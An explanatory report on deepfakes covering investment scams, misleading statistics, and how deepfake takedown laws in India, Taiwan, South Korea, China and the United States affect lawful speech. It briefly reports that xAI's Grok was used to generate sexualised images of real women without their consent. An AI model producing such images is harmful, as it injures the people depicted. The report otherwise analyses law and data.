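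Politicians' faces appear in many of the investment scams. Fenimore Harper, a British communications firm, found 143 advertisements on Facebook in December 2023 and January 2024 in which a deepfake of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promoted a fake scheme. They may have reached 400,000 people and cost less than £13,000 to run. Keir Starmer's face replaced Sunak's after the 2024 election. In April 2025 Spanish police arrested six people over a scheme that used AI videos of well-known figures and took about €19 million from 208 victims. Scammers also often use Musk's face. An 82-year-old American told The New York Times that he had lost more than $690,000 after watching a fake Musk recommend an investment.

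These advertisements harm voters without changing any votes, and studies of election deepfakes usually leave them out. Platforms also earn money from them, so they have less reason to look for these advertisements than for fake nudes.

### Where the popular statistics come from

Two of the most quoted figures come from one source. In 2023 Home Security Heroes, an American website that reviewed identity-protection products, said it had found 95,820 deepfake videos online, 550% more than in 2019, and that 98% were pornographic. The 2019 figure came from Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake detection, which had found 14,678 videos, 96% of them pornographic. The increase from 14,678 to 95,820 is 553%.

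The rise compares two organisations' searches, four years apart, and works out at about 60% a year, though people sometimes quote the whole four-year increase as an annual rate. Both counts drew heavily on sites that exist to host deepfake pornography, so a pornographic share in the high nineties is unsurprising. The 98% figure was probably fair for the deepfakes people collected and posted on such sites in 2023. It leaves out audio, and it doesn't describe 2026, when anyone can make a video of a public figure for a joke or an advertisement.

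The 3,000% figure comes from Onfido, a company that checks customers' identities for banks. It reported in late 2023 that attempts to fool its checks with deepfakes had risen 31-fold in a year. The figure covers attempts against Onfido's own clients, not successful thefts, and the company sells protection against such attempts.

A rise like that can come from a tiny base. Suppose a police force records 2 deepfake frauds one year and 62 the next, an increase of 3,000%. If ordinary frauds in the same area rose from 40,000 to 44,000, the increase would be only 10%, but there would be 4,000 more frauds instead of 60.

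The IWF's figures for 2025 show the same effect with real numbers. AI videos rose by 26,362%, from 13 to 3,440. Reports containing AI abuse material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The total number of AI images and videos rose by 14%. If that total includes the 3,440 videos, still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The IWF, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies, called the 26,362% rise "frightening" in its January announcement. The percentage is so large because there were only 13 videos in 2024, but 3,440 videos of child abuse is still a large number.

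Forecasts can also mislead by including fraud that doesn't involve AI. In 2024 Deloitte, a consultancy, predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The starting figure can't be a measure of AI fraud, because it is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023. The FBI linked $893 million to AI in 2025, less than a tenth of Deloitte's starting figure.

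### Attention to elections and attention to women

Critics of the early coverage say that fear of election deepfakes drew attention away from pornographic deepfakes, which were already doing harm. Sophie Maddocks, a media researcher, argued in 2020 against treating pornographic and political deepfakes as separate problems, because people use pornographic ones to silence women like Ayyub. Sceptics can make the same mistake as the journalists they criticise if they look only at elections, find little damage and declare the whole alarm overblown.

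The choice of remedies supports this argument. In 2019 Facebook launched a contest for software that detects deepfakes and committed $10 million to it. Detection helps a voter who doesn't know whether a video is real, but does little for a schoolgirl whose classmates know the picture is fake because they made it. The US Congress held its hearing on political deepfakes in 2019 but did not pass a law against publishing intimate ones, the Take It Down Act, until 2025. Virginia made sharing deepfake pornography a crime in 2019, so the neglect was greater in newsrooms and in Congress than in some state legislatures.

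Free-speech advocates can accept that these harms are serious and still object to a particular law, because it may not reduce them or may remove too much lawful speech. Who is affected also depends on whether legislators punish the person who made the image, order the platform to delete it, or restrict the tool, as Minnesota has done in a law that xAI is challenging.

In a study cited by Fontana and colleagues, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted AI-made nudes on X and reported them. X quickly removed the images reported for breach of copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. A legal duty evidently changes what platforms do, which is a good argument for having one. But copyright complaints are also a well-known way to remove criticism, because platforms seldom check them closely.

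In the other study, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) followed three forums where people made intimate deepfakes and found that a new American law had not reduced activity there. These users had sought out a place to make such images, so they may be the hardest to deter. People who asked Grok for one out of curiosity might respond differently to a law, but nobody has tested that.

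## Have governments outside the United States used deepfake rules against their critics?

India's government has used deepfake rules against its critics, though mostly indirectly. In February 2026 it issued rules on AI-generated media that also cut the deadline for platforms to obey any official removal order from 36 hours to three. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then hid millions of posts from Indian users, including news reports, satire and footage of police at protests. Few of the hidden political posts that journalists and digital-rights groups have traced were deepfakes.

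### India's draft and its final rules

Deepfakes became a national issue in India in November 2023, when a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread. That month Prime Minister Narendra Modi complained about a video that he said was a deepfake of him dancing. Fact-checkers found that the man in the video was a lookalike.

On 22 October 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), which dealt almost entirely with synthetic media. The explanatory note gave the misuse of deepfakes as the reason for the rules, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. The draft covered anything made or altered by computer that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", which is wide enough to include a retouched holiday photograph. AI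 tools would have had to label their output prominently, and large platforms would have had to ask users whether an upload was synthetic and then check the answer. The draft left the 36-hour removal deadline unchanged.

On the same day, the ministry finalised a separate amendment that made removal orders harder to issue. From 15 November, only officers of certain ranks could send notices, each notice had to contain specified details, and the government had to review its notices every month. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* presents these requirements as safeguards for transparency and accountability.

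India published its final deepfake rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They improved on the draft in some ways. *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*, from the Software Freedom Law Center, an Indian digital-rights group, welcomed the exclusion of plain text and good-faith editing, and the distinction between lawful and unlawful synthetic media. But the rules also gave platforms three hours instead of 36 to remove any post that a court or an authorised official told them was unlawful. The grounds include defamation, contempt of court and anything else that a law prohibits, according to the legal news site SCC Online (2026). CCIA's *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules*, a protest from a trade association of technology companies, points out that the October draft did not include the shorter deadlines for all content, so the public never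 had a chance to comment on them.

Platforms had been working to the three-hour limit for more than five months when some reports in August 2026 made it sound new. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* covered a junior minister's reply in parliament on 6 August, and other outlets wrote that the ministry had announced the limit that day. The minister was describing the February rules. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), a list of printing corrections dated 26 February, gives their official number and publication date of 10 February.

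The new limit looks suspicious because the ministry consulted the public about deepfakes and then sped up the removal of other content too. One innocent explanation is that victims needed faster help. In January 2026, between the draft and the final rules, people were using Grok to undress women in images on X, and MeitY gave the company 72 hours to report on its response. Thirty-six hours is a long time for a victim to wait. But the February rules dealt with that problem separately, by cutting the time platforms have to act on complaints about nudity or impersonation from 24 hours to two. The needs of victims do not explain why a police officer who thinks a post is defamatory should also be able to have it removed within hours. Still, nobody has produced a remark like the one by Malaysia's deputy minister in 2018, which showed what officials there wanted the power for. The claim that the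 alarm was a pretext is plausible for India but unproven.

### From order to removal

An order to remove a post usually works like this.

1. An authorised official, most often in a state government or state police force, enters the post's address into Sahyog, a government portal that passes notices to platforms. The notice relies on Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act.
2. The platform has three hours to act. According to Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, Meta has reportedly connected its own systems to Sahyog, so that software carries out the order and no employee reads it.
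3. If the platform misses the deadline, it risks losing its safe harbour, which is its protection from liability for what users post. A court could then hold it responsible for the post.
4. The platform hides the post from people in India, though readers abroad can still see it. The February rules also require automatic blocking of identical copies.
5. The user gets a notice that cites a "legal request" or an "automated system". Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* explains that the company normally tells users which authority made the request, but not in India and six other places, mainly for legal reasons.

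A platform has a strong incentive to comply at step 3, because the rules don't penalise it for wrongly removing a lawful post, while keeping the post up means taking a legal risk for a stranger. The law firm JSA (2026) notes that removals under the rules do not endanger safe harbour, even when automated tools make them.

Meta did face consequences for removing a video by Modi from Facebook in July 2026. The removal was apparently an accident, and Meta soon restored the video. A parliamentary committee gave Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, three days to apologise and threatened the company's safe harbour. The fact-checking site Alt News reported that Meta's head of global affairs flew in and apologised to a minister. Most of the journalists whose posts Meta hid that month got no reply to their emails.

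Officially, users can complain to the platform's grievance officer and then appeal online to a government-appointed committee. But users told Alt News that their notices offered no appeal and did not say what was unlawful about the post. The remaining way to find out is to sue, which few people can afford. When 4PM News Network, a YouTube channel with 8.4 million subscribers, challenged a block in the Delhi High Court, the government filed an affidavit accusing the channel of questioning India's military response to a terrorist attack and amplifying Pakistani propaganda.

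Sahyog is older than the deepfake rules, and so is the use of Section 79(3)(b) to order removals. India also has a formal blocking power, Section 69A of the same Act, which requires the government to record its reasons and follow a set procedure. SFLC.in's *Censorship by Uncertainty* argues that officials use Section 79(3)(b) to get round those safeguards. The Karnataka High Court rejected a similar argument by X against Sahyog in September 2025, and X appealed. The February rules removed the time in which a company might have questioned an order made under this existing power.

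### Whose posts disappeared

By 21 May 2026, India's IT ministry had blocked the X account and website of a satirical group called the Cockroach Janta Party, citing national security. The deepfake rules played no part in the block, which was made under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, according to I-CONnect's *The Republic of Cockroaches*. The group had started as an Instagram page that month, after India's chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. It soon had more followers than any real Indian party, and its protests over leaked exam papers forced the education minister to resign in July.

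They are a more likely factor in the takedown of posts by people who reported on the protests. On 21 July Maktoob Media, an independent news outlet, uploaded a video about how right-wing channels were misrepresenting the protesters. Its editor said that Instagram removed it within minutes, with a notice citing an automated system that the IT rules required. An official could hardly have watched the video and sent an order that quickly, so software had probably matched something in it. Instagram used the same wording when it hid four posts by the news site Scroll, including two about people injured by police pellet guns in Kashmir. Alt News lost a post showing that a video of armed Sikhs clashing with police was a month old. People had been sharing the video as proof that separatists had joined the protests.

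Officials from several parties used removal orders. In June police in Telangana, a state run by the opposition Congress party, asked X to remove 41 posts about an attack on a teacher. In August dozens of news posts critical of the chief minister of Kerala vanished from Facebook. He and his home minister, both from Congress, denied asking for this and said that posts favourable to them had gone too. Meta told one broadcaster that it had acted on a legal request from the government. It restored the posts, but nobody has established who sent the request. These cases look more like the result of letting hundreds of officials use a quick procedure in private than a single plan by Modi's ministers to silence dissent.

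In October the Cockroach Janta Party and opposition parties protested in Delhi against the removal of voters from the electoral rolls. Police detained thousands of people, and Instagram hid a reel with more than 11 million views that showed a woman clinging to a pole while officers tried to take her away. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) tracked restrictions on posts about the protest. According to Iyer, the group had counted more than 200 by the middle of the month.

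On 10 October, the day of the protest, MeitY also sent Meta an advisory asking it to ensure that its recommendation algorithms did not expose users disproportionately to "a single or limited set of narratives". A further draft amendment would require platforms to follow such advisories to keep their safe harbour. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) opposed the amendment in April because it would also extend government controls on news to ordinary users. Amnesty cites a press report that the government was considering a one-hour deadline.

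### What the figures show

Meta restricted 28,000 items in India from January to June 2025 and 41,400 in the next six months. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million there from January to June 2026. That was a fifth of all the content Meta restricted under local laws worldwide. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million.

Meta's takedowns in India were rising before the deepfake rules. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) reports that government orders led Meta to take down three times as much in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2023. But the 131-fold increase in restrictions took only six months, and the timing suggests that the February rules caused most of it. Zahra (2026), in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*, reports that Meta attributes most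 of the restrictions to automated compliance, not to a matching rise in orders.

The government's own count supports this. Its press office said that authorities had flagged 298,000 web addresses across all platforms between March and July, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). Even if all of them were on Facebook or Instagram, they would equal only about 5% of the items that Meta hid in the first half of the year. The two periods overlap by only four months, but that can't explain so large a gap. Software must have found most of the other items Meta hid, probably by looking for copies.

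The government says the removals are mainly about crime. Its press office says most of the content that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre flagged in the past two years involved cross-border fraud, child sexual abuse material or offences against women and children. That may well be true of the centre, but the statement doesn't cover state governments, which flagged 82% of the 298,000 addresses. An official who spoke anonymously to DW also denied any intent "to target legitimate criticism".

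SFLC.in examined posts removed after the youth protests and found that most were political. Its paper *Censorship by Uncertainty* describes about 40 cases from the first eight months of 2026 in which news outlets and journalists lost posts or whole accounts. It also counts 24 blocking orders over a single bill on redrawing constituencies. One order blocked a joke by the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy about a regional party's inconsistency on the bill.

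These findings can both be right. SFLC.in collects cases that bear on free speech, many of which come to light because the person affected complained in public. Someone whose fake investment advertisement is removed is unlikely to complain to a civil-liberties group. The list therefore shows that removals reached lawful criticism many times, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the 5.44 million was political. Only Meta or the government could work that out, and neither has published the orders.

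The totals also do not show how much the deepfake provisions contributed. The three-hour limit and the duty to block copies apply to every kind of content, so they could have produced the same increase without any rules on synthetic media. Meta's list of what it restricted includes AI-generated depictions of public figures, but also online gaming, threats to sovereignty, harassment and material that stirs up religious hostility. In 2025 India banned online games played for money. Gambling advertisements are often copied, and they could make up most of the total or very little of it.

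The best evidence of officials acting against political deepfakes predates the new rules. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 22,000 items under court orders about AI content showing local politicians, over half of everything it restricted in India in that period, according to Meta's *India*. Meta does not describe the items, so they could include both forged confessions and obvious cartoons. If many were satire, the court orders would be a larger case of deepfake alarm silencing critics than any SFLC.in has documented.

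### Automated checking

The February rules keep the draft's requirement that large platforms check whether an upload is synthetic before publishing it. Hundreds of millions of Indians post on these platforms, so only software can do this, and even a good detector will make many mistakes when most uploads are real.

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 1% are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a detector working on compressed, cropped and re-recorded clips.

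| | Flagged as synthetic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real files | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 flags, 49,500 are wrong, or about 84%. The detector correctly classifies 95% of both real and synthetic files, but there are 99 real files for every synthetic one, so the 5% of real files it misjudges outnumber the synthetic files it catches. For half its flags to be right, it could misjudge no more than about 1% of real files. The share of wrong flags falls as synthetic media become more common. If 20% of uploads were synthetic, about 17% of the flags would be wrong.

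Under the rules, a file wrongly flagged as AI-generated would normally be labelled as such for viewers, not deleted. The label would be a nuisance on a holiday video, but on genuine footage of a policeman beating someone it would give the policeman the liar's dividend. He wouldn't even have to deny the beating, because the platform would already have called the recording a fake. SFLC.in welcomed a clause that limits the duty to what is technically feasible, but the clause sets no limit on errors.

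The government's press office has argued for automation by saying that Indians post 78,703 items every 68 seconds, too many for people to check, and that one of these might reasonably be unlawful. If that is right, a tool that looked for unlawful posts with the same error rates as the detector above would flag nearly 4,000 lawful posts for each unlawful one. The estimate of one unlawful post every 68 seconds seems to come from the number of takedown notices. At that rate there would be about 194,000 notices in five months, close to the nearly 200,000 orders that Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom group, counted for March to July. In that case, the government has treated each notice as proof that a post was unlawful.

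Blocking identical copies is simpler, and software rarely mistakes one file for another. But this kind of blocking repeats any mistake in the original order and ignores context. A fact-check that reproduces a misleading clip contains the same footage as the post it corrects. That may be how Alt News lost its report on the old video, since the rumour and the correction showed the same clash.

### Taiwan

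Taiwan amended its election laws in 2023, several months before a presidential election in which people expected Chinese interference. The amendments define a deepfake as false words or conduct, made by computer synthesis or other technology, that others could mistake for real, so an obvious caricature doesn't count.

Only the person depicted can start the removal procedure. A candidate who finds a suspected deepfake of himself applies to the police and pays a fee for a forensic examination. If the police conclude that it is a deepfake, he sends their findings to the platform or broadcaster with a written removal request. The platform or broadcaster then has two days to take the item down and can be fined if it doesn't. The procedure runs only from the official announcement of an election until the day before the vote.

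By October 2026 no one had used the procedure, so officials could not have used it to censor people, but this also raises doubts about whether it is useful. A fake can mislead voters before the police finish examining it, and a candidate can usually get a faster result by denouncing it in public or complaining to the platform. In August 2023 a fake recording appeared in which Ko Wen-je, a presidential candidate, seemed to criticise a rival's trip to the United States. He could not have used the procedure because the recording came out before the election was officially announced.

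Besides providing for removal, the same amendments in Taiwan made it a crime to spread deepfakes of candidates in order to affect an election result, with a prison sentence of up to seven years. We can't tell from the unused removal procedure how much satire, if any, the threat of prison discouraged.

### South Korea and Canada

South Korea went further than Taiwan. Since January 2024 it has been illegal, in the 90 days before a vote, to make or share AI-generated campaign material that is hard to tell from reality, even if it is labelled. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. The law would have banned the AI version of Yoon Suk Yeol that his own campaign used, with his full consent, to answer voters' questions in the 2022 presidential race.

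South Korea's National Election Commission, an independent constitutional body, looks for violations and asks platforms to delete them. It acted on 388 items during the 2024 parliamentary election and on more than 10,000 during the 2025 presidential election. The increase could reflect better tools, closer monitoring or an unusually bitter contest after Yoon's removal from office. The commission polices material about all parties, so its enforcement is less likely to favor one of them. But a ban that applies whether or not anyone was deceived or harmed will also cover jokes and harmless campaign material.

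The clearest attack on a critic in South Korea used a power that predates the new deepfake law. In February 2024 a 46-second video appeared to show Yoon, by then president, confessing to incompetence and corruption. Its maker had called it an imaginary confession. At the request of the police, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, whose members the president appoints, had platforms block 23 copies on the ground that they could cause social confusion. Police and newspapers called the video a deepfake, but it was a real speech cut up and rearranged, which needs no AI. The alarm about deepfakes helped make the removal of ordinary political satire look like a defence of the election.

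Canada's election law of 2026 restricts deceptive deepfakes but exempts parody. That would protect something like the Yoon video if officials and judges recognised it as parody. Canada took a similar approach in 2018, when it banned material that falsely claims to come from a party or candidate. Under that law, the accused must prove that the material was parody or satire. This is better than no defence, but it may not reassure someone deciding whether to post a joke. The 2026 law is too recent to have much of a record.

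### China

Chinese regulators responded early to deepfakes. In the summer of 2019 an app called Zao let users put their own faces into film scenes, and within months the government banned the use of deepfakes to spread false news. Broader rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023. They forbid using the technology to make content that endangers national security, harms the country's image or disrupts social order. They also require a person's consent before someone edits their face or voice, a protection that many victims in democracies would welcome.

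China's rules cover text as well as pictures. In 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man for using ChatGPT to write fake reports of a fatal train crash, and announced it as the province's first case since the rules took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China said the first phase of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and dealt with over 3,500 AI products. It gave examples of fraud, pornography and impersonation, but nobody outside the agency can check how much of the content was political.

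China's deepfake rules probably made little difference to its critics. The censors could already delete whatever they liked, and the police held the man in Gansu for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge they have used against dissidents for years. Because China's censorship came before the alarm about deepfakes, the country is a weaker example than it seems of that alarm leading to censorship.

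### Which safeguards made a difference

In Taiwan, an official can use the removal procedure only if he is a candidate and the video is a fake of him. This does more to prevent abuse than a careful definition would, because the government has no part in choosing the targets. In India, the official who objects to a post also decides whether it is unlawful, and the platform then has three hours to remove it. South Korea's law covers a smaller range of content than India's, but it lets the authorities search for violations, and they have found thousands.

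Taiwan also requires someone to establish that an item is a deepfake before it is deleted. Most of India's safeguards apply after a removal or operate inside the government. The monthly review it introduced in November 2025 may not find that an order was wrong until several weeks after a protest has ended. Allowing only senior officers to issue orders did not prevent the removals of 2026. A better safeguard would be a check by someone outside the government before removal.

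Leaving the decision to judges did not keep the number of items low in India, where court orders accounted for the 22,000 about local politicians. Much depends on whether the person who posted an item can answer before the judge decides, and on whether one order can cover thousands of posts.

Differences in political culture could also explain part of the contrast. Taiwan has competitive elections, a lively press and a government with reason to be cautious about censorship after decades of martial law. India's officials were already ordering more removals each year before the three-hour limit. With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of a law from the habits of the people who use it. But the sudden change within India is harder to attribute to culture, since the same officials and the same company were involved in 2025.

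India could keep its two-hour removal limit for complaints about nudity and impersonation. That limit already covers most intimate deepfakes, and the complaints come from victims rather than officials. Going back to 36 hours for everything else would give platforms time to review other posts, such as those about the police, before hiding them.

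## Do deepfake laws in the United States reach lawful speech?

Some deepfake laws do reach lawful speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of which reached ordinary political satire. The Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, covers images that American courts rarely protect, but it gives platforms little reason to check whether a complaint is true. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people control over digital copies of their voice and face, would cover far more speech than the Take It Down Act.

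### Lies, parody and overbreadth

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations. Prosecutors had charged Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who had never served in the armed forces, after he told a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Medal of Honor. Four of the six justices in the majority wrote that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The other two thought Congress could punish some lies, but only with a narrower law.

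Laws that punish lies usually require proof of a specific harm. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and lost something as a result. Defamation requires that the lie damaged someone's reputation, and a public figure must also show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In 2013, Congress replaced the Stolen Valor Act with a law that covers only people who lie about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit. So an American legislature can't ban deepfakes simply because they are false.

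Parody has its own legal protection. In 1983 Hustler magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1988 that he could not collect damages for his distress, because no reasonable reader would have taken the advertisement as fact. This rule is harder to apply to deepfakes, because a parody that uses a cloned voice is funny partly because it sounds exactly like the real person, and some listeners will think it is real.

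A statute is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of lawful speech along with the unlawful. A judge can strike down the whole of an overbroad statute, even when the state could have punished the person who challenged it, because other people may be keeping quiet out of fear. Judges struck down the 1996 ban on images that only "appear to be" of children for this reason. Since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), judges have had to compare a law's constitutional applications with its unconstitutional ones before striking down the whole law. A law that singles out speech by its subject or opinion must also survive strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state must have a compelling reason for the law and use the least restrictive means available.

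### California's election laws

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted an imitation of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement on 26 July 2024. In it, a clone of her voice said she had been chosen as "the ultimate diversity hire". *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, notes that he had labelled the video a parody. Musk then shared it without the label. Spoto's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". Newsom signed the two bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued within minutes.

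The first law, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million Californian users to let people report "materially deceptive" election content, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the definition. It protected candidates, election officials and elected officials, among others. The *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) cites the trial court's finding that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, and that there might be several hundred thousand elected officials nationwide.

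The second law, AB 2839, banned people from posting realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, or to undermine confidence in the election result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue the person who posted it for damages, including someone who had only reposted it. Satire was allowed if it carried a notice saying it had been manipulated.

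Judge John Mendez ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one. He also objected that the law went well beyond defamation and fraud, since it applied even if nobody believed the fake or was harmed by it. Because almost anyone could sue, he wrote, the law invited malicious lawsuits and let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar".

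Mendez also thought the exemption for satire was worthless. It required a notice so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer would not take a position.

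The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the fake Biden call in New Hampshire and an expert who said that political deepfakes influence voters. That was generous to the state, given how little effect researchers could find in 2024, but he still struck down the law. His reasoning about alternatives to the law is less convincing. He said California could rely on fact-checking, citing evidence that X's crowd-sourced Community Notes and its chatbot Grok were already working at scale. The Brennan Center's tests of chatbots make that look optimistic.

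Newsom's post is the closest equivalent in the United States to the Malaysian deputy minister's remark about 1MDB. It shows that he wanted the law to cover a parody of a politician from his own party. But legislators introduced both bills in February 2024, weeks after the Biden call and five months before Kohls made his video, so they can't have introduced them to punish Kohls. Kohls's lawyers say that the legislature, in coordination with the governor's office, replaced an exemption for satire with the notice. If they are right, that change is better evidence of intent than the post.

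Newsom said he signed the bills for a different reason, to prevent AI from undermining public trust through disinformation (The Washington Times, 2025). After the first ruling against the state, in October 2024, his spokesman told Fortune (2024) that "satire remains alive and well in California". The state also had support from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group that usually worries about government power, which filed a brief defending AB 2839 (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case*, 2025). Mendez noted that even this group conceded in its brief that the law covered more than existing rules on impersonation.

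California appealed in September 2025. X filed its answer on AB 2655 with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in March 2026. Mendez's order on AB 2839 protects only Kohls and the two other named plaintiffs from enforcement, one of which is the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Anyone else would have to make the same argument in court, though they could cite his ruling.

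Critics predicted that officials would use California's laws against satirists. AB 2839 was in force for only 15 days before Mendez first blocked it, so that prediction was never properly tested. His finding that the law's text covered Kohls's video still strongly supports the critics.

### Minnesota's election law

More than half of the states now have a law on election deepfakes. Most require a label, but Minnesota's May 2023 law makes sharing an election deepfake a crime. The law, quoted in part in Reason's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), applies in the 90 days before an election to anyone who shares a deepfake without the consent of the person it shows and who knows, or should know, that it is a deepfake. The sharer must also intend to injure a candidate or influence the result.

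Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his Harris video. They have lost so far, but on grounds that leave the main question open. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law. States United, which helps the state defend the case, reports in *Kohls v. Ellison* that she held the law does not cover clearly unbelievable material such as parody.

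Provinzino also threw out an expert statement on the dangers of deepfakes, submitted in favour of the law. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, had used ChatGPT to help draft it, and it cited articles that did not exist.

A federal appeals court upheld the refusal to suspend the law in February 2026. The judges found that Franson had waited too long by asking for the suspension 16 months after the law passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). They found that Kohls could not sue because his video's title contained the word "parody", so the law did not apply to him. His lawyers asked the full court to reconsider, pointing out that the title does not appear in the video and that the text of the law makes no exception for words that accompany a video (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026).

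The court refused. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Provinzino rejected one of X's claims in December 2025 because the company had not shown that it would spread a deepfake to influence an election. None of these rulings decided whether the law is constitutional.

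Under the judges' reading, Kohls can post his video in Minnesota without fear of prosecution, but people who share it have less assurance. A title often disappears when someone downloads and reposts a video, and Musk's version did not mention parody. The intent requirement doesn't help them much either, because people who share political satire usually want to influence an election.

The satirist who went to court over fear of prosecution has not been prosecuted. The law's benefits are also hard to find. State laws on election deepfakes, including the milder ones that require labels, did not keep unlabelled AI ads out of the 2026 midterms.

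### The Take It Down Act

Congress had a much stronger case for acting on intimate images. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas turned her Instagram photographs into fake nudes. Snapchat left them up for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act's ban on knowingly publishing intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for their duties, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images in January 2026, before that year was up, so X was not yet under a federal deadline to remove them.

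For images of adults, the criminal part requires prosecutors to show that the image was not a matter of public concern and that the publisher either meant to cause harm or did cause it. A deepfake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. State supreme courts in Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld similar laws on real intimate images. Laws on AI-made intimate images are easier to defend than laws on political speech. A commentator on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) made the same distinction while discussing Minnesota's separate ban on nudification tools. A judge has twice declined to block that ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

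Most of the criticism concerns the second part, which tells platforms to remove images on request. The request has to come from the person in the image, or someone acting for them, and must contain:

1. a physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent, with any information that helps the platform to judge this;
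4. contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and its duplicates. If it fails, it faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Act also protects a platform from lawsuits over images it removes in good faith, even if they turn out to be lawful.

Copyright law has had a removal procedure since 1998. A person whose post is removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the material after about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim owes damages. The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice and sets no penalty of its own for a false request.

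These safeguards are weaker than they sound. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sent a counter-notice, and YouTube put the video back after several weeks. She also sued Universal over the claim, but they did not settle until 2018. Adding a similar penalty to the Take It Down Act might not deter many people.

Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital-rights groups predicted that platforms would remove anything a complainant described as an intimate image, because 48 hours is too short to investigate and removal carries no risk. They also expected small companies to rely on automated filters. They pointed out that the exemption for matters of public concern in the Act's criminal part does not apply to the removal duty.

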